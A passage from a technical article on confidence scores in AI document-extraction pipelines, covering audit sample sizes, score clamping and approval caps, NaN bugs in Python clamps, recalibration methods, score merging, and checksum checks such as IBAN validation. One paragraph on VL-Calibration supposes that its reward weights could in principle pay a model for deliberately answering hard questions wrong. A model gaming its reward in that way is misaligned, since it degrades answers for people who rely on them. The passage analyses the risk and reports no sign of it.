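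$$\text{design effect} \approx 1 + \rho(B - 1)$$

Here $B$ is the number of audited fields per document, and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors cluster within documents, from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (the fields in a document are all right or all wrong). With ten fields per invoice and $\rho = 0.11$, the design effect is about 2, close to what Gurram measured on receipts and forms. An audit of 300 fields from 30 invoices then provides about as much information as 150 independent fields. Finding no errors would put an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate, and the company would need about 600 fields to lower that limit to 1%.

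Drawing fields at random from a month's accepted fields reduces this problem, because most of them will come from different invoices, but the reviewer then has to open a new document for almost every field. Errors can also cluster by supplier, since an extractor that confuses the subtotal with the total on one layout may do so on every invoice that uses it. If one supplier sends most of the invoices, even 300 fields from 300 different invoices may provide much less evidence than 300 independent fields.

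## What does clamping a score do, and what does it leave undone?

Clamping forces a score into a fixed range by replacing any value beyond a limit with that limit. With a range of 0 to 1, a score of 1.2 becomes 1.0 and −0.3 becomes 0.0. Clamping takes one line of code and no labelled documents, so it is easy to mistake for a simple form of calibration.

### Four practices with one name

Developers use the word for at least four different things:

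| Practice | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range clamp | Forces a score into 0 to 1 | 1.2 becomes 1.0 |
| Approval cap | Keeps a model's own score below the threshold for automatic acceptance | With a gate at 0.90, 0.95 becomes 0.80 |
| Log-odds clamp | Keeps a score away from exactly 0 and 1 before a formula combines it with other scores | 1.0 becomes 0.99 |
| Minimum rule | Uses the lower of the model's score and a score from independent evidence | 0.95 and 0.70 give 0.70 |

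A range clamp only keeps a score within set limits, while an approval cap is a policy that the model may not approve its own answers. The phrase "scores are clamped" in a pipeline's documentation could refer to either.

### When does a clamp change the gate's decisions?

Suppose a clamp has a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$, with $a \le b$. It turns a score $s$ into

$$c(s) = \max(a, \min(b, s))$$

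and the gate accepts the field if $c(s) \ge t$, where $t$ is the threshold.

If $a$ is below $t$ and $b$ is at or above it, the clamp doesn't change any of the gate's decisions. It can lower a passing score only as far as $b$, which still passes, and raise a failing score only as far as $a$, which still fails. If $b$ is below $t$, every clamped score fails, so every field goes to a person. The only remaining case is that $a$ is at or above $t$, where every clamped score passes and the gate accepts every field.

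The invented batch of 2,000 fields from the first section shows all three. Its scores are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65, and the gate is at 0.90.

| Clamp range | Fields accepted | Errors accepted | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 1,000 | 130 | 0.065 |
| 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 130 | 0.065 |
| 0 to 0.90 | 1,000 | 130 | 0.040 |
| 0 to 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 to 1 | 2,000 | 410 | 0.140 |

Clamping scores to a range of 0 to 0.90 reduces ECE by more than a third, but the gate still accepts the same 130 errors. ECE falls because 0.90 happens to be closer than 0.95 to the true accuracy of those fields, 87%. If 97% of them had been correct, the same clamp would have widened the gap from 2 points to 7. Unlike a correction learned from labelled examples, a clamp does not depend on which answers were right, so it can improve calibration only by luck.

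Clamping a score just before the gate is a safety rule that controls whether a high score is enough to approve a field. The clamp prevents approval by score only if its upper limit is below the threshold.

Small configuration changes can disable an approval cap. A cap of 0.90 blocks every field if the gate requires a score above 0.90, but it blocks none if someone changes the gate to accept 0.90 as well. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 to reduce the review queue would disable a cap of 0.80, because the cap would then be above the threshold. The gate would accept 1,600 fields from the batch on the model's score alone, including 250 errors. The software should check that the cap is below the threshold every time it starts.

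### Using the model's score only as a veto

An approval cap sends every field to a person unless something other than the model's score can approve it. The minimum rule provides a way to do this. Suppose a separate check, such as a second reading of the page, gives its own score $e$, and the model's score is $m$. The lower of the two reaches the threshold only if both do:

$$\min(m, e) \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad m \ge t \text{ and } e \ge t$$

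Clamping takes the lower of the model's score and the check's score, so a field that fails the check goes to review even if the model's score is high. A field that passes the check can still go to review if the model's score is low. With an average, a high model score could make up for a low check score. Scores of 0.99 from the model and 0.85 from the check average 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.90, while their minimum doesn't.

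The minimum rule can never accept more errors than the check alone, but it can raise the error rate among accepted fields. Suppose the check alone accepts 1,000 fields, of which 50 are wrong. If low model scores send 400 correct fields to review, the 50 errors remain among 600 accepted fields, and the error rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays at about 5% and reviewers have 400 more fields to check. Since the stated scores in the tests by Jin and colleagues ranked fields only modestly well, a company should measure how many additional errors the rule catches before paying for the extra review.

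The rule also treats both scores as if they were on the same scale. If 0.90 from the model and 0.90 from the check correspond to different error rates, the company can set a separate threshold for each score and require both scores to pass.

### Keeping scores away from 0 and 1

Some pipelines combine several scores by converting each to log-odds and adding them up. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are

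$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so 0.5 contributes nothing, 0.99 contributes 4.6, and 1.0 contributes infinity. This sum gives a valid probability only if each score is calibrated, the sources are independent, and the answer had an even chance of being right beforehand. An extractor's scores rarely meet all of these conditions, and a score of exactly 1.0 causes trouble even when the rest are reasonable. It outweighs any amount of finite evidence against it. If another source scores the same field 0.0, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which computers represent as NaN, or "not a number".

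A log-odds clamp prevents this, but the choice of limit can decide the result. Suppose the model scores an invoice total at 1.0 and two other checks each score it at 0.05:

| Model's 1.0 becomes | Its log-odds | Combined probability | Gate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.22 | Review |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.73 | Review |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.97 | Accept |

The gate uses only the combined score, so the result about $a$, $b$ and $t$ does not apply to the clamp on the model's score.

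A limit of 0.9999 implies that the model is wrong on only one in 10,000 of these fields. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 labelled fields with no errors to support that limit, compared with about 300 for a limit of 0.99. If the company has labelled only a few hundred fields, 0.99 is about the highest limit it can justify.

### Scores on the wrong scale

A range clamp can turn a mediocre score into a perfect one. Nanonets, which sells a document extractor, returns its overall confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. If the pipeline expects a score from 0 to 1, a 62 clamps to 1.0 and passes any gate. Other mix-ups have different effects:

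| Raw score | What it is | After clamping to 0–1 | Gate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | A score out of 100 | 1.0 | Accept |
| 4 | A classifier's logit | 1.0 | Accept |
| −0.010 | The log-probability of a token with a probability of 0.99 | 0.0 | Review |

The last mistake wastes reviewers' time but is easy to notice, because every field goes to review. Mistakes that produce 1.0 are harder to spot. Scores such as 62 and 88 would quickly reveal the problem in a log, but the clamp changes them to 1.0 before they are logged.

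Dividing scores above 1 by 100 doesn't fully solve the problem, because a score of 1 out of 100, nearly the lowest possible, would stay at 1 and pass. Each source's configuration has to specify the scale, since software cannot reliably infer it from one number.

### Scores that are not a number

NaN also reaches pipelines when a calculation fails or a model cannot process an image. For example, *Fix the pipeline writing invalid scores as `None` instead of `nan`* (Dayer, 2021) changed a biometrics pipeline to record invalid scores as NaN.

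In Python, comparing NaN with a number using >, < or == always returns false. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, warns in its Python coding guide that NaN can therefore pass range checks. The guide's example program should reject any package that takes the total weight above 100, but it accepts one whose weight is NaN because the total becomes NaN, which never tests as greater than 100.

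A clamp can make the problem worse. These four lines of Python return the same result for every ordinary number but not for NaN:

| Clamp | Result if `x` is NaN |
|---|---|
| `max(0.0, min(1.0, x))` | 1.0 |
| `max(0.0, min(x, 1.0))` | 0.0 |
| `min(1.0, max(0.0, x))` | 0.0 |
| `max(min(x, 1.0), 0.0)` | NaN |

Python's `min` starts with its first argument and replaces it only if a later one is smaller, so the order of the arguments matters. If `x` is NaN, `min(1.0, x)` returns 1.0 because NaN is not smaller than 1.0, and a field with no valid score gets the highest possible score. *Behaviour of max() and min() with equal keys* (Woodcraft, 2010) describes the same behaviour for ties, where both `min` and `max` return the first of the equal items.

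If NaN survives the clamp, whether the field gets reviewed depends on how the gate is written, because NaN tests false both for "at least 0.90" and for "below 0.90". A gate that accepts only scores of at least 0.90 sends the field to review, while one that reviews only scores below 0.90 lets it through.

### A published clamp that cannot act

vlm.md's *Structured Output with Confidence Scores* (2026), a recipe for extracting fields from poor images, includes both a range check and a clamp. It uses Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether data has the expected form. The recipe first declares that confidence must be a number from 0 to 1. It then adds a validator, a function that clamps the score to the same range with `max(0.0, min(1.0, v))`. According to Pydantic's *Validators*, a validator like this one runs in "after" mode unless the developer chooses another, which means that it runs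 after the library's own checks. A score of 1.2 therefore fails the range check and never reaches the clamp. Any ordinary number that does reach the clamp is already between 0 and 1, so the clamp has nothing to change.

NaN may once have been an exception. Debian's *test_float.py*, a copy of the tests for Pydantic's core, shows that a float with a range limit now rejects NaN. The title of an earlier change, recorded in CodSpeed's *Don't accept NaN in float and decimal constraints*, implies that older versions let NaN past the range check. With those versions, NaN would have been the only score the recipe's clamp could meaningfully change, and the clamp would have wrongly approved it by turning it into 1.0.

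Switching the validator to "before" mode would make the clamp work, but the clamp would then change a score of 62 to 1.0 before the range check could reject it. The recipe is safer without the clamp.

The range check also accepts some values that aren't numbers. By default, Pydantic converts the text "0.95" to a number and the value `true` to 1.0, so a model that answers `"confidence": true` is recorded as fully confident. In the tests, strict mode rejected both.

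When the check rejects a score, the recipe sends the error message back to the model and asks again, up to three attempts in total. If all three fail, the program raises an exception. One malformed score can therefore stop processing of the whole document, including fields with usable scores, and the document reaches a reviewer only if other code catches the exception. A retry may also produce a correctly formatted score that is no more reliable. A model that first wrote 62 might then write 0.62 or 0.95, and the recipe doesn't check which is more accurate.

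### Missing scores

A field with no confidence score should go to review, but a default score in the schema can let it skip review. Pydantic does not validate default values unless a developer turns this on. If the default is 1.0, every field without a score passes the gate, and neither the range check nor the clamp runs.

A default of 0.0 is safer for the gate, and some services already use it. Google Cloud returns 0.0 in its speech-recognition results when it has not set a confidence. According to Google Cloud, its Vision service includes confidence by default in document mode but omits it from ordinary text detection unless the customer sets a flag. One customer, silviop, set that flag and reported in *OCR Detect Text .Net does not return score* that the confidence was still 0 for all the text returned. A gate would have sent all of this text to review, which would have taken a lot of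 reviewers' time but let no errors through.

Recording missing scores as zeros can distort calibration measurements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled fields have no score, the pipeline records them as 0.0, and 95 of them are correct. The reliability table's row for zero scores then has a gap of 95 points and adds 0.095 to ECE, even if every real score is perfectly calibrated. The log should mark these scores as missing instead of recording them as 0.0.

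Extend's sample code handles missing OCR scores well at the review gate. It treats a missing score as 0 only when comparing it with 0.90, so the field goes to review and the stored value stays empty. Scores can be missing for part of a page. According to Extend's *OCR word confidence on parse chunk and block metadata*, the values for a region are empty if the service produced no word-level confidence there.

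Sometimes the model omits a whole field, not just its score. The vlm.md recipe lists the requested fields in its prompt, but its review function checks only the fields in the model's response. If the model leaves out the diagnosis code on a medical form, the code appears in neither the approved list nor the review list. The gate should loop over the requested fields and flag any missing ones for review.

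### A safer order of checks

These failures have a common remedy, which is to check that a number is a valid score before clamping it. After parsing the response, the software checks the score's type and scale, sends missing or malformed scores to review, and only then applies any clamp. It keeps the raw value throughout. The code below does this with a gate at 0.90 and an approval cap of 0.80:

```python
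T, CAP = 0.90, 0.80
SCALE = {"model": 1, "check": 100}    # top of each source's scale
EPS = 1e-6                            # room for rounding error

if not 0 <= CAP < T <= 1:
    raise ValueError("CAP must be below T")

def to_unit(raw, source):
    """Return a score from 0 to 1, or None if it is unusable."""
    if isinstance(raw, bool) or not isinstance(raw, (int, float)):
        return None                   # missing, text, true or false
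    top = SCALE[source]
    if not -EPS * top <= raw <= (1 + EPS) * top:
        return None                   # out of range, infinite or NaN
    return max(0.0, min(1.0, raw / top))

def decide(model_raw, check_raw=None):
    model = to_unit(model_raw, "model")
    check = to_unit(check_raw, "check")
    if model is None:
        final = None
    elif check is None:
        final = min(model, CAP)       # approval cap
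    else:
        final = min(model, check)     # minimum rule
    return {"accept": final is not None and final >= T,
            "final": final,
            "model_raw": model_raw, "check_raw": check_raw}
```

A model score of 0.95 with no check becomes 0.80, and the field goes to review. If the same model score has a check score of 98 out of 100, the final score is 0.95 and the gate accepts the field. If the model score is 62, NaN, `true` or missing, there is no final score and the field goes to review.

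The range clamp is still there, but it now corrects only rounding error. Adding up probabilities on a computer can give 1.0000000000000002, and rejecting a field for that would be pointless.

The check's score needs the same validation as the model's. In Python, `min(0.95, x)` returns 0.95 if `x` is NaN, so if the check failed to produce a number, the model's own score would be enough to approve its answer. Here `to_unit` turns that NaN into a missing score, so the approval cap applies.

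The code raises an explicit error if the cap is too high. An `assert` statement would be shorter, but Python skips assertions when it runs with its optimization flag, as Pydantic's documentation points out.

If the model's scores unexpectedly change from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale, this code rejects every score above 1 and sends those fields to review. It would still misread a score of 1 out of 100 as 1.0, so someone should stop the gate and check the configuration if rejections suddenly rise.

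A permanent log should keep the returned record for accepted fields as well as reviewed ones. The routing record in the vlm.md recipe includes scores for the fields under review but only values for the accepted ones. A company that kept only the routing record could audit accepted fields for errors but could not tell what scores the wrong values had received.

### Does a cap throw away useful information?

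An approval cap gives different scores the same value, which loses their order. With a cap of 0.80, the fields in the invented batch that scored 0.95 and 0.85 both score 0.80, and AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.62.

The raw score is worth keeping after capping because it can still set the order of the review queue. Suppose 2,000 fields are waiting and reviewers have time for only 1,000 today. If they start with the lowest raw scores, they find 280 errors. If they start with the lowest capped scores, with ties ordered at random, they find about 254. A completely random order gives about 205. The software can sort by the raw score without showing it to reviewers. Sorting helps little if the extractor gives almost every field the same score.

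The main drawback of a cap is the reviewer time it takes, and sorting the queue does not reduce that. Without another source of approval, people have to check all 2,000 fields, including 1,590 that were already correct. A cap makes sense for fields where an error is very expensive, or where the company has an independent check that can approve most of them.

### Caps and hard zeros in a working system

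rms-nav's *Confidence Calibration (Shared Sigmoid-of-Linear Combination)* documents both kinds of limit in software that works out where a camera was pointing from the moons, planets and stars in its images. It uses several techniques to do this, and each returns a position with a confidence score. The software multiplies measurements of the result by fixed weights, adds them up and applies the sigmoid function to get a number between 0 and 1.

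One technique finds the centre of a bright blob. Its developers consider that weaker evidence than fitting the visible edge of a moon or planet, so they cap its confidence at 0.4, however good the measurements look. If the approval threshold were above 0.4, a result based only on a blob could not pass.

The edge-fitting technique sets confidence to 0.0, whatever the other measurements are, if the best position lies on the boundary of the search area or the software classifies the fit as spurious. In the documentation's worked example, a good fit scores 0.79 but would score 0.0 if it had stopped at the boundary. This hard zero is a clamp with both limits at 0, so any gate above 0 sends the result to review.

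An invoice pipeline could use the same design. It might set a total's confidence score to zero if no matching amount appears in the page's OCR text, and cap the score at 0.80 if a match exists but nothing confirms that it is the amount payable.

The software checks its settings before processing any images and stops if a rule refers to a measurement that does not exist. It can also log each raw measurement, its contribution to the score, and whether a cap or hard zero applied. By default, these details appear in the ordinary log only when confidence is 0.1 or lower. Otherwise, they go to the more detailed debugging log. A blob capped at 0.4 would not appear in the ordinary log, so a company copying this design should store the raw values for every capped field.

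The documentation calls the resulting scores "calibrated", but a cap of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of blob positions are correct. It also warns that the formula uses a technique's reported measurements even if they are wrong. An invoice pipeline that uses OCR text for its hard zero has the same weakness, because a misread digit could give a correct total a score of zero or falsely match an incorrect one.

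## Can labelled examples turn the score into a probability?

Unlike a clamp, labelled examples can turn the score into an estimated probability, because they show how often the extractor was right at each score. Recalibration uses them to learn a function $g$ that replaces a raw score $s$ with the estimated share of correct answers at that score. If fields with a score of 0.97 are right 87% of the time, $g(0.97)$ should be 0.87. Recalibration doesn't change the extractor or its answers.

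### Four corrections on ten fields

Suppose a company has labelled ten fields, and six are correct. Their raw scores average 0.86, which is 26 points too high. Ten fields are far too few for real use, but they are enough to show how four common methods work:

| Raw score | Correct? | Histogram binning | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
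| 0.70 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | No | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | No | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.93 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.97 | No | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.98 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

**Histogram binning** sorts the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of answers in that bin that are correct. With two bins of five fields, the lower bin has two correct answers (0.40) and the upper bin has four (0.80). The method makes no assumption about how scores relate to accuracy, but each bin needs enough fields for a reliable estimate. If a bin is 87% accurate, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 percentage points with 50 fields and 1.3 with 700. The corrected score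 also jumps at the edge of a bin, so raw scores of 0.90 and 0.93 become 0.40 and 0.80.

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve:

$$g = \sigma(az + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $z$ is the model's logit or, as in the table, the log-odds of its score. Fitting $a$ and $b$ to minimize cross-entropy loss on the ten labelled fields gives $a = 0.63$ and $b = -1.03$. A score of 0.97 has log-odds of 3.48, and 0.63 × 3.48 − 1.03 = 1.16, which the sigmoid converts to 0.76.

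With only two numbers to learn, Platt scaling can work with little data. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a guide to a widely used Python library, considers it most effective for small samples, or for underconfident models with similar errors at both ends of the scale. It fails if the true relationship has a different shape. The curve is exactly right if the values of $z$ for right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same variance $v$, because then

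$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right} \mid z)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid z)} = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{v}\, z + \text{constant}$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean of one distribution. If the variances differ, the formula gains a term in $z^2$ that Platt scaling cannot fit. scikit-learn warns that this can be a problem when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as errors are in a good extractor.

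**Temperature scaling** divides all of a classifier's logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax. In the earlier mail-sorting example, logits of 8, 2 and 0 gave a top score of 0.997, although the classifier labelled only 95% of new pages correctly. A temperature of about 1.8 minimizes the loss on those pages and lowers the top score to 0.95 without changing the label.

If an extractor returns only one score per field, the nearest equivalent is to divide its log-odds by $T$, which is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero. For the ten fields, $T$ is about 3.6. The corrected scores average 0.65, still 5 points too high, because $T$ alone sets both the level and the spread. Dividing by $T$ also cannot move a score across 0.5, so fields with a score of 0.60 would still have a corrected score above 0.50 even if they were right only 20% of the time.

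**Isotonic regression** fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The usual algorithm sorts the fields by score and gives each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging groups this way until no value is lower than the one before. In the table, 0.70 is right and 0.75 is wrong, so both become 0.50, and the same happens to 0.85 and 0.90. The error at 0.97 first merges with the correct answer at 0.95 to give 0.50, which is lower than the value of 1 at 0.93, so all three become 0.67.

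Isotonic regression can correct any distortion, as long as higher scores are at least as accurate as lower ones, but it overfits small samples. For example, the two 1.00s in the table are each based on one correct field. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression performs as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 samples.

More flexible methods do not necessarily work better. Guo and colleagues started with a 110-layer image classifier that had an ECE of 0.165 on photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.013, histogram binning to 0.027 and isotonic regression to 0.050. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix of about 10,000 numbers learned from 5,000 images, raised it to 0.255. On a set of news articles, histogram binning did slightly better than temperature scaling (0.036 against 0.041). When a classifier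 was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.0085, most of the methods made its calibration slightly worse.

### Fitting and testing on different fields

Histogram binning and isotonic regression both have an ECE of zero on the ten fields if each corrected value has its own bin, because each corrected value is the share of correct answers among the fields that have it. This doesn't show how well calibrated the corrected values will be on the next ten fields, so the company has to measure ECE on labelled fields that it did not use for fitting. It should split the data by document so that errors from one bad scan do not appear in both sets.

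The fields used to fit the correction must also be new to the extractor. According to scikit-learn, a model performs better on its own training data, so a correction fitted to that data would give scores too close to 0 and 1. A company that fine-tuned its extractor on 500 labelled invoices therefore needs other labelled invoices to recalibrate it.

### Why a correction leaves the ranking alone

Suppose $g$ is strictly increasing, so a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. For any two fields,

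$$g(s_1) > g(s_2) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s_1 > s_2$$

AUROC depends only on whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, so Platt scaling cannot change it here, because it preserves the order of the scores. The ten fields form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher raw score in 17 of them, so AUROC is 0.71 both before and after scaling.

For the same reason, the company's gate accepts the same fields with a threshold of $t$ on the raw score as with $g(t)$ on the corrected score. A gate at 0.95 on the raw score accepts four of the ten fields, including one error. Platt scaling turns 0.95 into about 0.70, and a gate at that value on the corrected score accepts the same four fields.

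Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, so it gives some fields with different raw scores the same calibrated score. In the example, these ties raise AUROC to 0.79, because a tied pair counts as half and some of the tied pairs were previously in the wrong order. But that AUROC is measured on the data used for fitting, and ties can also lower AUROC on new fields. Ties also leave fewer possible thresholds for the gate. A company that wanted to accept fields with a raw score of 0.97 but not 0.93 can do so only if it keeps the raw scores.

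Other methods can change the order too. Histogram binning reverses the order of two bins if the higher one is less accurate. Platt scaling reverses the whole ranking if the fitted $a$ is negative, which can happen when higher scores are wrong more often. Temperature scaling never changes which label a classifier picks, but with three or more labels it can change which page has the higher top score. Suppose one page has label probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another has 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 changes the top scores to 0.47 and 0.52, so the second page moves ahead.

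None of these methods can distinguish between two fields with the same score. In the top row of the earlier reliability table, where scores averaged 0.97, histogram binning would give all 700 fields a score of 0.87, including the 91 wrong ones.

To separate them, the correction needs information besides the score, such as the type of field. With a separate correction for each type, the dates in that row get 0.97 and the invoice totals get 0.74. A gate at 0.90 then accepts the dates, 12 of which are wrong, and sends the totals to a person. The company could get the same result with a separate raw threshold for each type, but it would have to keep track of what each threshold means.

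Recalibration therefore gives a threshold the same meaning across extractors. A raw score of 0.97 from one extractor and 0.80 from another might both correspond to 87% accuracy. After recalibration, both scores become 0.87, so the company can compare the two extractors or switch between them without choosing a new threshold by trial and error.

### Merging two scores

A correction can also combine several signals, which may improve the ranking. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined the token probability of a VLM's answer with the model's stated confidence. They tested seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images.

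Their formula extends Platt scaling to five inputs: the log-odds of the token probability, of the stated confidence and of a measure of how closely the two agree, plus two measures of how far the model favours one option. None of the five weights can be negative, so stronger evidence never lowers the result. A second step adds a constant $\delta$ to every field's log-odds $f_i$ so that the average corrected score equals the measured accuracy:

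$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(f_i + \delta) = \text{accuracy}$$

Adding the same constant to every field keeps the order, so any change in the ranking comes from the merging.

The method usually improved calibration, but its effect on ranking was mixed. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, the merged score had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.419 for the better of the two original scores. But AUROC fell from 0.704 for stated confidence to 0.605 for the merged score. Token probability ranked these answers no better than chance (0.503), so including it probably made the ranking worse. For MiniCPM-V-2.6, the merged score's AUROC was 0.465, which is worse than chance. A company that merges scores should therefore check that the merged score ranks fields better than either original score does alone.

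Dang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, where one token identifies the answer, so their token measures would need adapting for an invoice total.

### Training a model to state better confidence

Training the model itself can change the score of each individual field, so the ranking argument does not limit it. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, describe how they trained the models that Yang and colleagues later examined. Each model rates its description of the image and its reasoning separately, from 0 to 10. After converting the ratings to a scale of 0 to 1, the method combines them with the harmonic mean:

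$$c = \frac{2\, c_{\text{visual}}\, c_{\text{reasoning}}}{c_{\text{visual}} + c_{\text{reasoning}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower rating than an ordinary average does. For ratings of 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.60.

The team used reinforcement learning with a reward of

$$R = y - 2(c - y)^2 - 0.4(c_{\text{visual}} - v)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $v$ is an estimate of how well the model saw the image. The middle term encourages calibration. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of $(c-y)^2$ is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is lowest when $c = p$.

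In principle, the weight of 2 can reward the model for deliberately answering hard questions wrong. Ignoring the last term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a matching confidence of 0.30 earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Average accuracy rose in the tests, so there is no sign that this was a serious problem.

Nobody had labelled the image descriptions as right or wrong, so the team estimated $v$ from the model's behaviour. The estimate is high when hiding 80% of the image changes the probabilities of the description's words a lot and the model's uncertainty about each word is low. The team scaled $v$ relative to the other examples in the same training batch, so the visual rating is trained to match a relative measure, not the probability that the description is right. Across 1,500 descriptions, the underlying estimate separated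 those Gemini 3 Pro judged right from those it judged wrong with an AUROC of 0.746.

The team trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on 13 benchmarks. The table gives averages, including those for RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single confidence score:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, original | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
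| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Some of the drop in ECE comes from more accurate answers. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 21 points, which could explain about two-thirds of its ECE drop even if its average confidence had stayed the same. Higher accuracy does not by itself explain the rise in AUROC.

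Splitting the confidence score in two did not help on its own. Adding a second rating to RLCR without training it to match $v$ gave an ECE of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.682, almost the same as before. The improvement came from the extra training signal about the image. When the images were removed from one set of mathematics problems, the trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. This suggests that the trained model would be better at recognizing a page it cannot read, although a missing image is much easier to detect than a blurred digit.

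The gains also varied by task. On MMMU-Pro, the trained 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335. Xiao and colleagues did not test field extraction. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model through an API cannot apply it.

### When a correction expires

A correction applies to one extractor on one stream of documents. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to train the model, fit the correction and test the result all come from the same distribution. A live pipeline can break that assumption in several ways.

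The same score may correspond to a different accuracy in a new model version. Suppose the old version was right on 87% of fields scored 0.97, and the new one is right on 96%. The old correction still converts 0.97 to 0.87, so a gate at 0.90 sends all of these fields to review unnecessarily. If accuracy falls instead, the gate accepts more errors than the company expects. A new prompt can also change the accuracy at a given score, especially for verbalized confidence.

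A new scanner or camera can change a model's accuracy without changing its scores. A correction fitted on the clean photographs in Ferdous's tests would raise a stated confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99. It would also do this for the very dark photographs, where only 22% of answers were right.

A correction shared across sources also becomes wrong when the document mix changes, as in the earlier example of digital PDFs and phone photographs. Separate corrections for each source remain right as long as accuracy within each source stays the same.

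Refitting takes almost no computing. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in a fraction of a second. Labelling the examples takes longer, about five and a half hours for 1,000 fields if each takes 20 seconds to check. Retraining takes far more computing than refitting. Xiao and colleagues report about 240 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips for the 4B model and 450 for the 8B model, and a company would have to repeat the training for each new base model.

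If only the overall accuracy has changed, the company can update the scores with fewer new labels by using the mean-alignment step from Dang and colleagues. Suppose 80% of fields have a corrected score of 0.95 and 20% have 0.80, so the average is 0.92, but accuracy in a new sample is 85%. Subtracting about 0.75 from every field's log-odds changes the scores to 0.90 and 0.65, which average 0.85. This step requires only an estimate of overall accuracy, and 300 independent fields would give that estimate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The step fails if the errors have moved to different fields, for example because the extractor misreads a new supplier's layout. In that case the company needs enough new labels to fit the whole correction again.

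## What can replace the model's own score?

Recalibration cannot separate a right field from a wrong one if both have the same score. To catch more errors without reviewing more fields, a company needs evidence other than the extractor's score. Some kinds take only a few lines of code to collect, while others require several more model calls per document.

To see what each check adds, take an invoice with these amounts:

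| Line on the invoice | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net | 1,235.42 |
| VAT at 20% | 247.08 |
| Total | 1,482.50 |
| Deposit received | 300.00 |
| Balance due | 1,182.50 |

The company asks for the amount payable, which is 1,182.50. The extractor returns 1,482.50 with a stated confidence of 0.95. Every digit matches the page, but the number comes from the wrong line.

### Format rules and checksums

The simplest check is a format rule, such as requiring that a date exist in the calendar or that an amount be a number. The wrong total passes this check because it is still a number, as would almost any misread amount.

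Checksums are much stronger, but only some fields have them. An international bank account number (IBAN) includes two check digits that depend on all its other characters. To test one, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on up to Z, which is 35), and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. For the sample Norwegian IBAN NO93 8601 1117 947, the steps are:

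1. Move the first four characters to the end: 86011117947NO93.
2. Replace N with 23 and O with 24: 86011117947232493.
3. Divide by 97. The remainder is 1, so the IBAN is valid.

If the extractor misreads the first 6 as an 8, the remainder is 91 and the check fails. Misreading one digit always changes the remainder, because it changes the number by $d \times 10^k$, where $d$ is between 1 and 9, and 97 is a prime that divides neither factor. The check also always fails if two different neighbouring digits are swapped. A random string of the right length passes about once in 97 tries.

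A valid IBAN can still belong to the wrong party. If the invoice prints the customer's own account for a direct debit, the extractor could return that IBAN as the supplier's, and it would pass the check.

Jin and colleagues included checksums in their system at OCBC but found that rules added little. The wrong values in their data were well formed, and none of the fields they used had a checksum their rules could test. One of their datasets was DocILE, a public collection of real invoices. According to Kumar, its 55 field categories include IBANs, but Jin and colleagues used only 19 field types, none of them IBANs. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how useful checksums would be for bank details.

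### Arithmetic between fields

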